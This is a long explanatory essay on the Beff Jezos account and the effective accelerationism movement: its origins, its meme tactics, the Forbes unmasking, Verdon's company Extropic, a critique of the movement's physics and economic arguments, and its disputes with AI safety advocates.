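# Beff Jezos, the X account that launched effective accelerationism

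## Who is Beff Jezos, and how did the account find its audience?

Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who runs a company developing chips for AI. He has used it since 2022 on X (then Twitter), first as @BasedBeffJezos and later as @beffjezos. In May 2022 he and a few other pseudonymous writers launched effective accelerationism, which followers shorten to e/acc and pronounce "ee-ack". The movement holds that AI and other technology should advance as fast as possible, and it treats people who want to slow AI down as opponents. The public did not know who ran the account until Forbes named Verdon on 1 December 2023. By then, well-known investors had put "e/acc" next to their names.

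The movement's name combines two older ones, accelerationism and effective altruism (EA). Accelerationism is a family of theories that call for intensifying capitalism and technological change. Its best-known writer, the British philosopher Nick Land, held that capitalism and AI would eventually collide in a "techno-capital singularity", as the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose explains in *The Automation Race*. After that point, no one would be able to contain technology. EA seeks the most effective ways to do good. It began with data-driven charity, and part of it now works on risks from AI.

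That part of EA overlaps with AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI, including human extinction. Many AI safety advocates favour caution, regulation or a pause. The field was small for a long time. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to these risks in 2005, and to the blogs and forums that formed around its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Technology workers in San Francisco knew these people or knew of them, which is one reason a parody of them could find readers there.

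### The launch

Verdon trained in theoretical physics, then moved into quantum machine learning, the use of quantum computers to run machine-learning methods. He helped write Google's software for the field and later worked at Alphabet's experimental laboratory, which is also called X. In a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he links the account to the secrecy of that job. Staff at the laboratory could not discuss their projects even with other Google employees. He said that guarding his speech had narrowed his thinking without his noticing, and that an anonymous account let him try applying ideas from physics to societies and economies. He also wanted readers to judge the ideas without knowing his credentials, and compared starting over anonymously to restarting a video game from zero while remembering how to beat it.

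In May 2022, Jezos posted "Introducing effective accelerationism" and called it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", slang for the corner of the site where technology workers trade manic and half-serious theories. Four pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, published a newsletter the same month. On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord followed it with *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which states the creed in the language of physics and refers readers to an "original post" by a writer named Swarthy. Sources differ on how many founders the movement had. The Free Press credits Jezos and bayeslord alone, and Verdon, speaking to Fridman, mentioned only bayeslord as his co-founder.

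Much of the early activity took place in Twitter Spaces, live audio rooms that anyone on the site can enter, which Jezos and bayeslord hosted late at night. According to The Free Press, the first ones drew fewer than ten people, later ones drew dozens, and by December 2023 they ran a few times a week and drew up to 10,000. That last number is a peak and probably not the size of the regular audience.

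Early written reactions were mixed. Several users asked what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja lamented that accelerationism had become a buzzword, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, called the group "absolutely bonkers". Roose came across e/acc in late 2022 and took it for a fringe novelty, a group of bored technology workers with persecution complexes who met online at night to complain that the world saw AI as a threat.

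The complaint had an audience. In a Space in 2023, Verdon said that friends who worked on powerful technologies got depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", and that he wanted an ideology with engineers and builders as its heroes. According to The New Atlantis, public opinion turned against the technology industry in the second half of the 2010s, and people who had thought they were improving the world spent years looking for a new account of what their work was for. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI risk a public subject. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over a thousand people signed at the start, many of them AI technologists. Anyone in the industry who disliked the letter now had a reason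 to look for the opposing camp, and e/acc already had a name and a place to meet.

This explanation fits the timing better than the account's writing alone does. The launch post appeared ten months before the letter, and the prominent supporters whose arrival can be dated came in 2023.

### How the memes worked

The pseudonym swaps the initials of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and the "Based" in the first handle is internet praise for someone who holds an opinion without apology. The name is a joke, but Verdon sincerely admires Bezos. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, quotes Verdon defending billionaires as people who can plan over decades or centuries, and crediting Bezos with having used "the techno-capital machine" to give customers what they want. Much of the account's humour likewise presents a sincere opinion as a joke.

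"E/acc" similarly copies the short form of effective altruism (EA) and reverses its programme, so every use of the label is also a jab at EA. It is short enough to fit in a display name, where anyone could add it for free and without making an argument. The tag then appeared beside everything that person posted, on any subject. It let followers recognise one another and made strangers ask what it meant. Parties, a logo, a flag and a merchandise shop came later. The Free Press reports that Verdon ran the shop himself and that Will DePue, who worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, designed the logo, an exponential curve.

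The launch post is the earliest example of the method. It is written like a product launch, with "introducing" at the top and an invitation at the end ("We hope you join us in this new endeavour"). In between, the author says that the product came out of a madhouse. Verdon later admitted to The New Atlantis that the post was a bit of a "shitpost", meaning a deliberately absurd or low-effort one. The mixture was useful to him because sympathetic readers could join, amused readers could repost it, and hostile readers who criticised it line by line would look humourless while spreading the name further.

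In a later, sharper post, bayeslord tells people to stop claiming that e/acc does not want anyone to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Bayeslord then approves of that work under another name, "reliability engineering", and ends by adding that "we also want the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". The post makes a substantial concession to AI safety and, within a few lines, insults the people who do most of that work. Readers could quote either part, depending on whether they wanted reassurance or a fight. I suspect this is part of why outsiders struggled to say what the movement stood for.

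The best-known reply to Jezos came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "you cannot out-accelerate me". Roose reports it as a joke, and it reads like one, but Altman still accepted the premise that acceleration is something to be good at, and claimed to be better at it than Jezos. The head of the leading AI company was using an anonymous account's private vocabulary, which helped the account more than a considered endorsement would have.

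A banner reading "Accelerate or Die" hung in a San Francisco nightclub in November 2023, a few hours after an OpenAI developer event. Roose describes hundreds of mostly young, mostly male guests dancing to a set by the musician Grimes. A second sign put the motto "Come and Take It" over a diagram of a neural network. Texan settlers flew those words over a cannon in 1835, and American gun owners have since adopted them, so the sign presented AI software as a weapon that the government wants to confiscate. The signs were party decorations, but Verdon has expressed a similar belief to the banner's in earnest. He told Fridman that "the options are to grow or die", and he told The New Atlantis that "degrowth is death".

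Grimes had warned the founders about this style months earlier, in a Space in March 2023. She said they were "freaking people out" and that frightened people at non-profits would press for regulation.

Verdon has been open about designing effective accelerationism to spread. He told Forbes that anyone who creates an ideology in the age of social media has to engineer it to go viral. He told Fridman that he thinks beliefs about the future are "hyperstitious", meaning they become more likely to come true because people hold them. In late 2021 and early 2022, he saw algorithms amplifying and spreading pessimism, and he felt a responsibility to engineer "viral optimism" in response. If he is right about hyperstition, spreading optimism helps bring about a good future, and memes are a reasonable way to spread it.

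The drawback is that readers cannot easily tell which posts he means. Studio Dirt reports that when Forbes asked about the difference between his manner and the account's, he said he was "just a gentle Canadian" and the intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified". That may well be true, but it is also a convenient way to explain his harshest posts after the fact, and followers drawn by the intensity had no way of knowing that he was gentler in person.

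### Reach and endorsements

The account was mid-sized by X's standards. Verdon told Fridman that he had just reached 50,000 followers when Forbes approached him. Studio Dirt, writing shortly after the unmasking, reported 67,100. If both numbers are right, the exposure quickly increased the account's following by about a third, though 50,000 is a round figure and may have been out of date when Verdon gave it.

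The prominence of the account's followers mattered more than their number. According to Roose, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began turning up in the movement's Spaces a few months after Roose first heard of it. By early September 2023, both Andreessen and Garry Tan, who heads the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had the tag in their X profiles, as The Irish Times (2023) noted in a puzzled paragraph about Silicon Valley's "latest obscure philosophy". In October, Andreessen listed Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of his own manifesto. On 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he posted "E/acc!", which Fortune (2023) took as a sign that he saw the dispute as accelerationists against doomers (the movement's word for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe). The New Atlantis says that others who took notice included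 Chris Prucha, co-founder of the software company Notion, Ciaran Lee, co-founder of Intercom, and the investor and former official Jim O'Neill, and that some of the group use the tag.

Andreessen's endorsement is the strongest of these, since he took part in the conversations and repeated his support over months. Tan is also an investor in Verdon's company, The Free Press reports. Altman made a joke and does not describe himself as e/acc. The Free Press also quotes an unnamed source who said that almost all of the 770 OpenAI employees who threatened to quit unless Altman returned were "of the e/acc mindset". I would put little weight on that, because the employees had other reasons to want their chief executive back, including their jobs and shares.

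Elon Musk is harder to classify as an ally or an opponent. Verdon credited him with restoring free speech on the platform and praised his plans for Mars. But Musk had signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause in training advanced AI, which is close to the opposite of what the account stood for.

An informal Twitter poll asked effective accelerationists about their politics and found a roughly even split between left and right. Such polls reach only whoever happens to see them, so this one shows at most that the early following was not uniformly right-wing. The pitch that drew people in was simple. In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds describes it as setting champions of progress against forces of doom and stagnation and demanding to know which side the listener is on.

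### How Forbes identified Verdon

Emily Baker-White asked in the headline of her Forbes article who @BasedBeffJezos was, and called him the leader of "the tech elite's" movement. Her team began by comparing the biographical details Jezos had disclosed with what was publicly known about Verdon. Verdon told Fridman that the reporters also went through his private Facebook account and filings with the US securities regulator. He said that the first reporter to contact him had only part of the picture, that colleagues at Forbes then pooled their notes, and that his investors called to tell him the magazine had worked everything out.

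The last piece of evidence came from recordings of Jezos speaking in Spaces. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compared his voice with Verdon's in public talks given under his own name, and calculated a likelihood ratio of 2,954,870.

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses explain the same evidence. Here the evidence E is the measured similarity between the recordings:

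LR = P(E | same speaker) / P(E | different speakers)

So the examiner's model makes that degree of similarity about three million times more probable if Verdon was speaking than if it was someone else from the reference population. This is a different statement from "the odds are three million to one that Jezos is Verdon", although the two are easy to confuse. To get from the first to the second one needs the odds before anybody listened to the tapes:

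odds afterwards = LR × odds beforehand

If an investigator had no other information and Verdon was one of eight billion people who might be Jezos, the same ratio would put the odds that he was Jezos at about 1 to 2,700, and he would almost certainly be the wrong man. With a million candidates, the odds would be about 3 to 1 in favour. If the biographical details had already cut the field to a thousand, they would be roughly 3,000 to 1. Matching those details therefore made the voice comparison decisive.

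The seven-digit figure is also more precise than a voice comparison can justify. The result depends on which speakers the examiner used for comparison, and a different microphone or a more compressed recording could change it substantially. A ratio calculated against speakers in general is weaker evidence for ruling out another man with the same accent and training. A voice match also identifies only the person talking in a Space, who may not be the person writing the posts. These limits did not affect the identification in the end, because Verdon confirmed it.

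Verdon acknowledged the account in an interview with Forbes before its article was published, and the day after the article appeared he posted a photograph of himself under his real name. He told Fridman that he had acknowledged the account because "they had me cornered", and because he owed it to his company to get ahead of the story. He began to give podcast interviews as himself, while Bayeslord stayed anonymous. Roose saw little sign that followers had lost interest now that they knew who Verdon was.

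Forbes said the article was in the public interest because the account's influence was growing. Mike Solana, a sympathiser who edits the technology newsletter Pirate Wires (2023), replied the next day that Verdon had an early-stage start-up and 50,000 followers, which was too little power to justify exposing anyone. He thought the real targets were Andreessen and Tan.

Opponents of e/acc objected too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and believes Verdon's programme could kill everyone, told Forbes to stop doxxing people. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, had been similarly exposed himself. In *Open Thread 305* he wrote that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues, but would avoid linking to Forbes for at least a year and never give its journalists an interview. The voice matching especially bothered him. People had excused his own exposure because he had revealed his name elsewhere,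 and he thought even they should agree that Forbes had crossed a line.

Part of the quarrel was over the meaning of "doxxing." Fridman said he had understood it to mean publishing where someone lives, while Verdon and his defenders meant revealing any identity that a person wants to keep private. I find the argument from follower numbers weak on both sides. Solana portrayed Verdon as having hardly any influence, but Verdon told Fridman that executives at AI companies "really cared" what his community thought of their moves. Verdon's worry that people could now put pressure on him through his job and his investors is serious, and the call to his investors shows how they might do it. The better case for disclosure is that, whatever his follower count, a campaigner for unrestricted AI was building a business that would profit from it, and his readers could not know.

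### Extropic

That business is Extropic, which Verdon founded in 2022 with Trevor McCourt, another former Google quantum researcher. By his account, he began work on it around the time he wrote the manifesto, after leaving Google and buying about $100,000 worth of graphics processors. The company was still in stealth when Forbes named him. Within two weeks, it announced $14.1 million in seed funding and promised an AI supercomputer built from first principles, "like an alien would".

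Ordinary computers spend energy to keep random thermal noise from disturbing their bits. Thermodynamic computing uses that noise to do part of the calculation, according to an article in Communications of the ACM that quotes Verdon. A generative AI model uses a great deal of matrix multiplication to compute a list of probabilities, then draws a sample from them. Extropic says that its "thermodynamic sampling unit" skips the multiplication and samples directly from a distribution that the user programs. If this works at scale, it could reduce AI's energy use. At first, though, it would suit only certain kinds of model, because the chip samples from energy-based models and most of today's leading systems are of another kind.

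In October 2025 the company announced the XTR-0, which OODA Loop's *Thermodynamic Computing* describes as a research prototype and a precursor to a planned production chip, the Z1. Wired's *Extropic Aims to Disrupt the Data Center Bonanza* reported that a handful of partners, including leading AI laboratories and representatives of several governments, had the first working chip. In July 2026 Quanta Magazine still called the field "nascent". Researchers had simulated thermodynamic computation in standard silicon circuits, and the basic concepts seemed to work in principle, but the technology was still some way from competing with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips.

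Verdon clearly has a commercial interest in faster AI. More AI means more demand for computing power, and the more energy it uses, the more an energy-efficient chip is worth. Rules that capped laboratories' computing power or paused large projects would shrink the market he hopes to enter. He also has both political and commercial reasons to oppose reliance on a few hardware suppliers. He told Fridman that this reliance is a point of failure and that he wants to multiply the ways of building AI hardware.

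He traces both the account and the company to the same shift in his thinking, from quantum physics to thermodynamics, near the end of his time at Alphabet, and describes a "synergy" between his two identities. Someone with his stated beliefs might well start such a company, so the fact that he did doesn't show that he argues for acceleration because it pays.

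## What did the account argue, and does the argument hold?

The fullest early statement of e/acc is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Jezos and bayeslord describe it as "quickly put together", and the points come in a loose order, but most of them fit into a single argument:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy (energy available to do work) and dissipate it, which raises entropy.
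2. Life began this way, and evolution, intelligence and capitalism are later forms of the same process.
3. Decentralised competition adapts better than central control, because it tries more things at once.
4. People should therefore help the process to accelerate, and leave markets to find out what AI is good for.

The step from biology to economics depends on "meta-organisms", the two authors' term for groups such as states and corporations that behave as a whole. These groups compete for resources inside a larger organism, civilisation. The authors count capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards the groups that are useful to civilisation.

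A footnote credits Nick Land with that last idea. Land and the e/acc writers both expect a techno-capital singularity, but Land expects the human species to disintegrate once AI improves enough. He treats capital as an autonomous force that is remaking society, and offers no assurance that anyone will benefit. Jezos and bayeslord describe the same process as the growth of civilisation and consciousness. They derive it from thermodynamics and also ask readers to have "faith" in it.

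Their other tenets are posthumanist. Jezos and bayeslord profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence. They reason that most free energy lies outside the solar system, so intelligence will have to take non-biological forms to reach it. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and add that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its offshoots. The last claim is true, but it gives the ancestors no reason to welcome their offshoots. It also leaves open whether humans would survive alongside their successors, a point on which safety advocates later pressed Verdon.

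Verdon has elsewhere described the goal as climbing the "Kardashev gradient". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses the energy available on its planet, Type II that of its star and Type III that of its galaxy. To match the Sun's output, humanity would have to use roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as it does now. The scale doesn't measure how well anyone lives.

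### Does physics favour whatever dissipates most?

The opening premise draws on dissipative adaptation, a theory the physicist Jeremy England developed at MIT. It concerns matter in warm surroundings that an outside source of energy, such as light or an oscillating field, keeps pushing on. Some arrangements of the matter absorb more of that energy than others, just as a swing goes higher if the pushes match its natural rhythm. The absorbed energy can carry the matter over an energy barrier that random thermal motion would rarely get it across. The matter then gives off the energy as heat, which leaves it without enough to go back. After many such steps, the matter may look well suited to its source of energy, even though nothing in it has reproduced.

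England built on an exact relation between irreversibility and dissipation. Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, illustrates it with a gas in a cylinder whose walls exchange heat with the surroundings. A piston compresses the gas at a steady rate. In the reverse process, the gas starts out compressed and the piston moves back at the same rate. Because the molecules move differently each time, the work required varies from run to run. The relation is:

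P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp((W − ΔF) / kT)

P_F(W) is the probability that the compression takes work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the expansion gives the same amount back. ΔF is the change in the gas's free energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The difference W − ΔF is the work the process dissipates.

Suppose the compression raises the free energy by 5 kT and one run takes 15 kT of work. That run dissipates the other 10 kT, and exp(10) is about 22,000. A compression that takes 15 kT of work is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as an expansion that returns all 15 kT. Ten kT is a tiny amount of energy. A burning match releases more than 10²³ kT, which makes the reverse process so unlikely that nobody has seen it happen.

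Jezos and bayeslord call their source the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", but no theorem has that name. Jarzynski's equality gives the free-energy change from an average over many runs of a process. It follows from Crooks's relation, which is more detailed. Fluctuation-dissipation relations are older, and connect a system's spontaneous jitter with its response to a small push. *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) contrasts Jarzynski's equality, which is exact, with the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which holds only to first order in the disturbance. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, the writer Molly White accuses Jezos and bayeslord of name-dropping the theorem to impress technologists. The results are related, though. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?*, by Cuneo, Jakšić and colleagues (2026), describes how two physicists in 1977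 derived a hierarchy of fluctuation-dissipation relations from a formula of the same kind as Jarzynski's and Crooks's. The label is careless, but how Jezos and bayeslord use the physics matters more.

Crooks compared a process with its own reverse, but the e/acc argument depends on comparing different futures. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, warns that the second comparison does not follow from the first: a path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but may still be less likely than a completely different path from the same starting point.

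A made-up example shows how. A system starts at A and can go to B, dissipating 10 kT, or to C, dissipating 2 kT. Over some fixed time, a system at B has a one-in-ten-million chance of returning to A, and a system at C has a one-in-ten chance. The same exponential rule then gives the chances of going forward:

- A to B: 22,000 × 0.0000001, or about 0.2%
- A to C: 7.4 × 0.1, or about 74%

The route to B dissipates five times as much as the route to C, but C is over 300 times as likely because a high barrier stands in the way of B. With no outside energy and unlimited time, the system would still end up mostly at B. Organisms and economies run on a constant supply of energy and do not settle down like that.

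England's own group made this point in the paper that the *Notes* cite, according to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In that paper, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compared two possible outcomes, II and III, of the same starting state:

ln [P(II) / P(III)] = Δ ln Ω + ln [R(II) / R(III)] + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. Ω counts the microscopic arrangements that make up an outcome, and R is the probability of returning from that outcome to the start, which is low when the barriers are high. Ψ is the average heat dissipated on the way, and Φ reflects how much that heat varies. All else being equal, more dissipation makes an outcome more probable. Jezos and bayeslord kept the Ψ term and dropped the other three. Perunov and colleagues state that maximising Ψ alone is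 "not predicted" to give a likely outcome, partly because driven systems produce much of their heat in cycles that cause no net change. Marsh also cites a simulation, co-authored by England, in which absorbing work drove irreversible change and the system ended up in states that were worse at absorbing work.

The link to reproduction is also weaker than the *Notes* suggest. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) derived a minimum for the heat that anything copying itself must give off, depending on how fast it grows, how durable it is and how much its internal entropy changes. He estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than three times its minimum. He found this impressively efficient, since half as much heat would be close to the physical limit. If nature favored dissipation for its own sake, we would expect the bacterium to be more wasteful.

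Even this minimum may have little bearing on real organisms. England's estimate depended on how unlikely a new cell is to turn back into the food it came from. Real bacteria die instead, at a rate of about one in 2,000 per generation. In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) put that rate into the formula and got a minimum of 7.6 kT, less than a cell gets from a single molecule of its fuel, ATP. The actual heat released is about 330 billion kT. Kolchinsky argues that copying and dying are separate chemical processes, so no universal law ties their rates to the heat from copying.

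More dissipation can also make living machinery work less well. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modelled kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells. Raising the concentration of ATP from 1 to 10 millimolar increased dissipation throughout, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. Their model of a chemical clock also ticked most regularly at an intermediate level of dissipation.

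Some physicists' work is friendlier to the e/acc reading. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, took England's ideas seriously as physics and accepted that a replicator which dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) summarises England almost as Jezos does, with systems more likely to follow paths of higher dissipation. Endres (2017), in *Entropy production selects nonequilibrium states in multistable systems*, found that a system with several possible steady states favours the one that produces the most entropy, "all else being equal", though he adds that nobody has proved the general principle. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) is still developing the principle, and notes both a successful prediction of temperatures in the Earth's atmosphere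 and a shortage of precise measurements.

Dissipative adaptation is a respectable hypothesis about driven matter under certain conditions, but it doesn't establish that matter will form "greater and smarter civilizations", because dissipation doesn't require intelligence. A forest fire releases in hours the energy that trees took decades to store. The *Notes* cover this gap by switching terms. They first describe matter as capturing free energy and turning it into "more entropy", but when they discuss civilisation, they describe it as turning free energy into "utility". Entropy and utility are different things, and the *Notes* give no argument connecting them.

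### From "is" to "ought"

Jezos and bayeslord argue that the universe leans towards civilisations that use ever more energy, and conclude that people should follow this "will of the universe". Even if the physics is right, the conclusion does not follow without a premise about what is good. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be.

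One of the first commenters on the *Notes* illustrated the objection with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. He spends the appointment explaining the chemistry of decay. Even if everything he said about decay were accurate, the family would still have no reason to accept his advice.

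The universe's "will" can't be a reason to favor acceleration in any case. If everything physics produces accords with that "will", then so do regulators, safety researchers and open letters in favor of a pause, which also evolved under the laws of thermodynamics.

Some supporters answer that the objection misses the point because anyone who fights the universe will lose. The technology blog Techdirt criticises the movement for this "technological imperative framed as inevitable". Death is also inevitable, but people still take antibiotics because it matters when and how they die. A refrigerator holds off a local increase in entropy for years without breaking any physical law, by releasing heat into the kitchen. The supporters' reply also undermines e/acc itself, because Jezos and bayeslord ask readers to help the process along, which makes sense only if human choices can change its speed.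 If they can, people can also choose to slow it down or steer it.

The same text contains a more defensible version of the argument. The authors want to maintain "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself", and argue that this requires new sources of energy and new places to live. They state this value openly, and most AI safety advocates share it. The remaining disagreement is a practical one about whether racing ahead makes the survival of life and intelligence more likely. Thermodynamics does little to settle that question, so the case for racing ahead has to rest on competition.

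### Fisher's theorem and the market

The *Notes* then draw on the statistician Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which connects the growth of a population's average fitness with the variance in fitness among its members. Jezos and bayeslord infer from this that a society should keep its variance high.

The arithmetic is easy to check. Take a population with two equally common types that breed true. One leaves 0.9 offspring per head and the other 1.1, so mean fitness is 1.00. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

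0.5 × (−0.1)² + 0.5 × (0.1)² = 0.01

In the next generation the types make up 45% and 55% of the population, and mean fitness is:

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 1.1 = 1.01

The mean has risen by 0.01. In general the rise is the variance divided by the mean, and since the mean here is 1, the rise equals the variance. If both types had a fitness of 1.00, selection would not change the mean.

Part of this carries over to markets. Firms differ, customers and investors reward some of them, and the methods of the successful ones spread. If a regulator forced every firm to use one method, nobody would find out whether another worked better. Verdon's interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold opens with a clip in which a speaker, apparently Verdon, makes the point in computer science terms. The speaker says that a searcher has to divide its effort between exploiting what it already knows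 and exploring for something better. He argues that free markets put "many walkers in the landscape of ideas", and that eliminating variance ends the exploration.

Other parts of the theorem apply less well to markets. It concerns the variance that parents pass on to offspring, whereas firms copy their rivals, merge and change strategy. In the theorem, selection also uses up variance. In the example, the fitter type makes up 98% of the population after twenty generations, and the variance has fallen from 0.01 to about 0.0007. Competition left alone can end in a monopoly, and keeping variance high may take deliberate effort, including antitrust law. Fitness in biology means only success at reproducing. The nearest equivalent in a market is profit, which a firm can raise by making a better product or by dumping waste in a river.

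The effect of variance also depends on where it occurs. Differences among many firms help an economy by letting good firms replace bad ones, but swings in the whole economy hurt it. An economy that grows by half one year and shrinks by half the next ends up a quarter smaller, though its average growth rate is zero. Selection can't improve a civilisation by letting it fail, because there is no other civilisation to take its place.

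### The case against central control

The case against planners is the best part of the *Notes*, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. A regulator's simplified model captures the immediate effects of a rule and perhaps the effects of those effects. The economy is chaotic, so small errors in the model grow. Information reaches the top late and distorted, because each layer of a hierarchy summarises what the layer below reported. Total surveillance wouldn't fix this, the *Notes* argue, since officials would still have to reduce what they saw to a model that a human can understand. A hierarchy is also fragile, because whoever corrupts the top controls everything beneath it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument about scattered knowledge in the 1940s, and the record of Soviet planning supports it.

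Applied to AI, the argument is that nobody can predict which uses of a new technology will be valuable, so a rule written early is likely to protect the wrong things and will be hard to remove. When one laboratory guesses wrong, others can reveal the error, but a single licensing authority would impose its wrong guess on everyone. The power to decide who may build advanced AI would also attract people who wanted to abuse it. People who worry about AI have good reason to take that seriously.

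But trial and error works only if someone survives the error. Markets handle even ordinary pollution poorly, because the harm falls on people outside the transaction, and catastrophes are harder still. A company worth $10 billion might consider a release with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $100 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and any profit above that makes the release look sensible to its shareholders. Compulsory insurance or strict liability could narrow this gap for moderate disasters, but not for human extinction, which would leave no one to sue and no insurer to pay.

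The *Notes* treat society's unpredictability as a reason to doubt regulation, yet trust that unrestrained AI development will turn out well. If society is too chaotic for officials to foresee what a regulation will do, it is also too chaotic for anyone to foresee that outcome.

Some regulation also leaves room for decentralized decisions. A liability rule or a safety test can forbid an outcome and let firms find their own way of avoiding it, which isn't central planning. Jezos and bayeslord object to "over-regulating", which suggests that they would accept some regulation, but they give no way to tell how much. In a footnote they imagine an archipelago of "network states" with different forms of government, competing for members and capital until a few good models emerge. That would test rules by experiment, as they want, but it would be of limited help with a danger that crosses borders,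 since the most permissive state would set the level of risk for all the others.

### Would unconscious minds lose the race?

Posthumanism also makes it important whether machines are conscious. If they are to carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars, a universe full of highly capable machines with no inner experience would be a failure even by e/acc's own standard. The *Notes* dismiss this worry in one sentence, saying that such "zombie" intelligences will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" against conscious ones.

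The authors offer no evidence for this, and it fits awkwardly with their claim that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale. If that were so, there could be no advanced zombies to outcompete. Otherwise, someone has to show why the zombies would lose.

In philosophy, a zombie is by definition physically identical to a conscious being but has no experience. It would use the same energy and make the same decisions, so competition would favor neither. A more realistic case is a machine that does the same work as a conscious mind by different means. It would be at a disadvantage if consciousness does something useful that an unconscious process can't do as efficiently. Consciousness might do so, and that could be why it evolved in animals. But people do many skilled tasks, such as typing or driving a familiar road, with little conscious attention, and if experience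 takes extra energy, selection for efficiency would tend to remove it.

Nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to settle whether a machine is conscious. A futurist sympathetic to e/acc agrees in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that people should align with the will of the universe, but thinks that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, "perhaps very different from today's physics". That uncertainty is a reason to find out which machines are conscious before handing the future over to them, and finding out takes time.

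## What were the fights with AI safety advocates about?

Effective accelerationists called people who wanted to slow AI development "doomers" or "decels". "Decel", short for decelerationist, covered anyone who wanted to slow or regulate technology. Followers used both words as insults, often for the same people, though expecting a catastrophe and wanting to slow down are separate views. A person can expect a catastrophe but think a pause would make it worse, or want liability rules for chatbots without having thought about extinction.

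The podcast Bankless applied the label "decel" widely. Its show notes for *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* listed interviews with four safety researchers under the heading "The Decels". The four included Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to training the most powerful systems, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made chatbots usable and is much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

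Zvi Mowshowitz, the writer who had condemned Forbes for naming Verdon, objected in December 2023 that most so-called decels are among the most pro-technology few per cent of the population. He said that he, Yudkowsky and almost everyone else who worries about extinction from AI strongly support nuclear power and most other inventions. For example, Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who urges caution about advanced AI, champions self-driving cars in *Nathan Labenz on recent AI breakthroughs and navigating the growing rift*, because a car has one purpose and won't "start doing science one day by surprise".

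Mowshowitz also thought the labels were bad tactics, because plenty of people outside Silicon Valley would choose to be "decels", contrary to what accelerationists assumed. He expected those people to be far less friendly to technology than the researchers e/acc was insulting.

Verdon explained a different theory of tactics to Steve Hsu on Manifold in 2026. He thought X's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, so opinion on any subject gathered at two extremes. AI safety advocates already held one extreme in the Bay Area, so he would take the "antipodal point", whatever his own views were, and play it as an "instrumental character". He said few people read a long, careful post, and he could send a hundred short ones a day. He believed policy drifts towards wherever opinion has gathered.

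Verdon had chosen his position partly for its distance from his critics' own, which helps explain why they found arguing with the account so frustrating. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes detractors who called the account "unhinged" and "absolutely toxic for the AI discourse". Mowshowitz, a safety advocate, called e/acc the "Waluigi" of effective altruism, after the villainous double of a Nintendo hero.

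### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the directors had ties to EA, and many accelerationists concluded that safety advocates had tried to wreck the leading AI company. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

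Until then the two sides had mostly argued about forecasts. Now accelerationists could point to an apparent case of "decels" using power, with hundreds of people's jobs and shares at stake. The story also reached many people outside the late-night audio rooms where e/acc began, and these newcomers first saw the dispute as a fight between two camps. Mowshowitz wrote a few weeks later that the discussion, already bad, had become much worse in a month, and that people kept demanding to know which side he was on. He was far from neutral, but Andreessen had also seen the crisis as a conflict between two sides.

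### Does Verdon accept human extinction?

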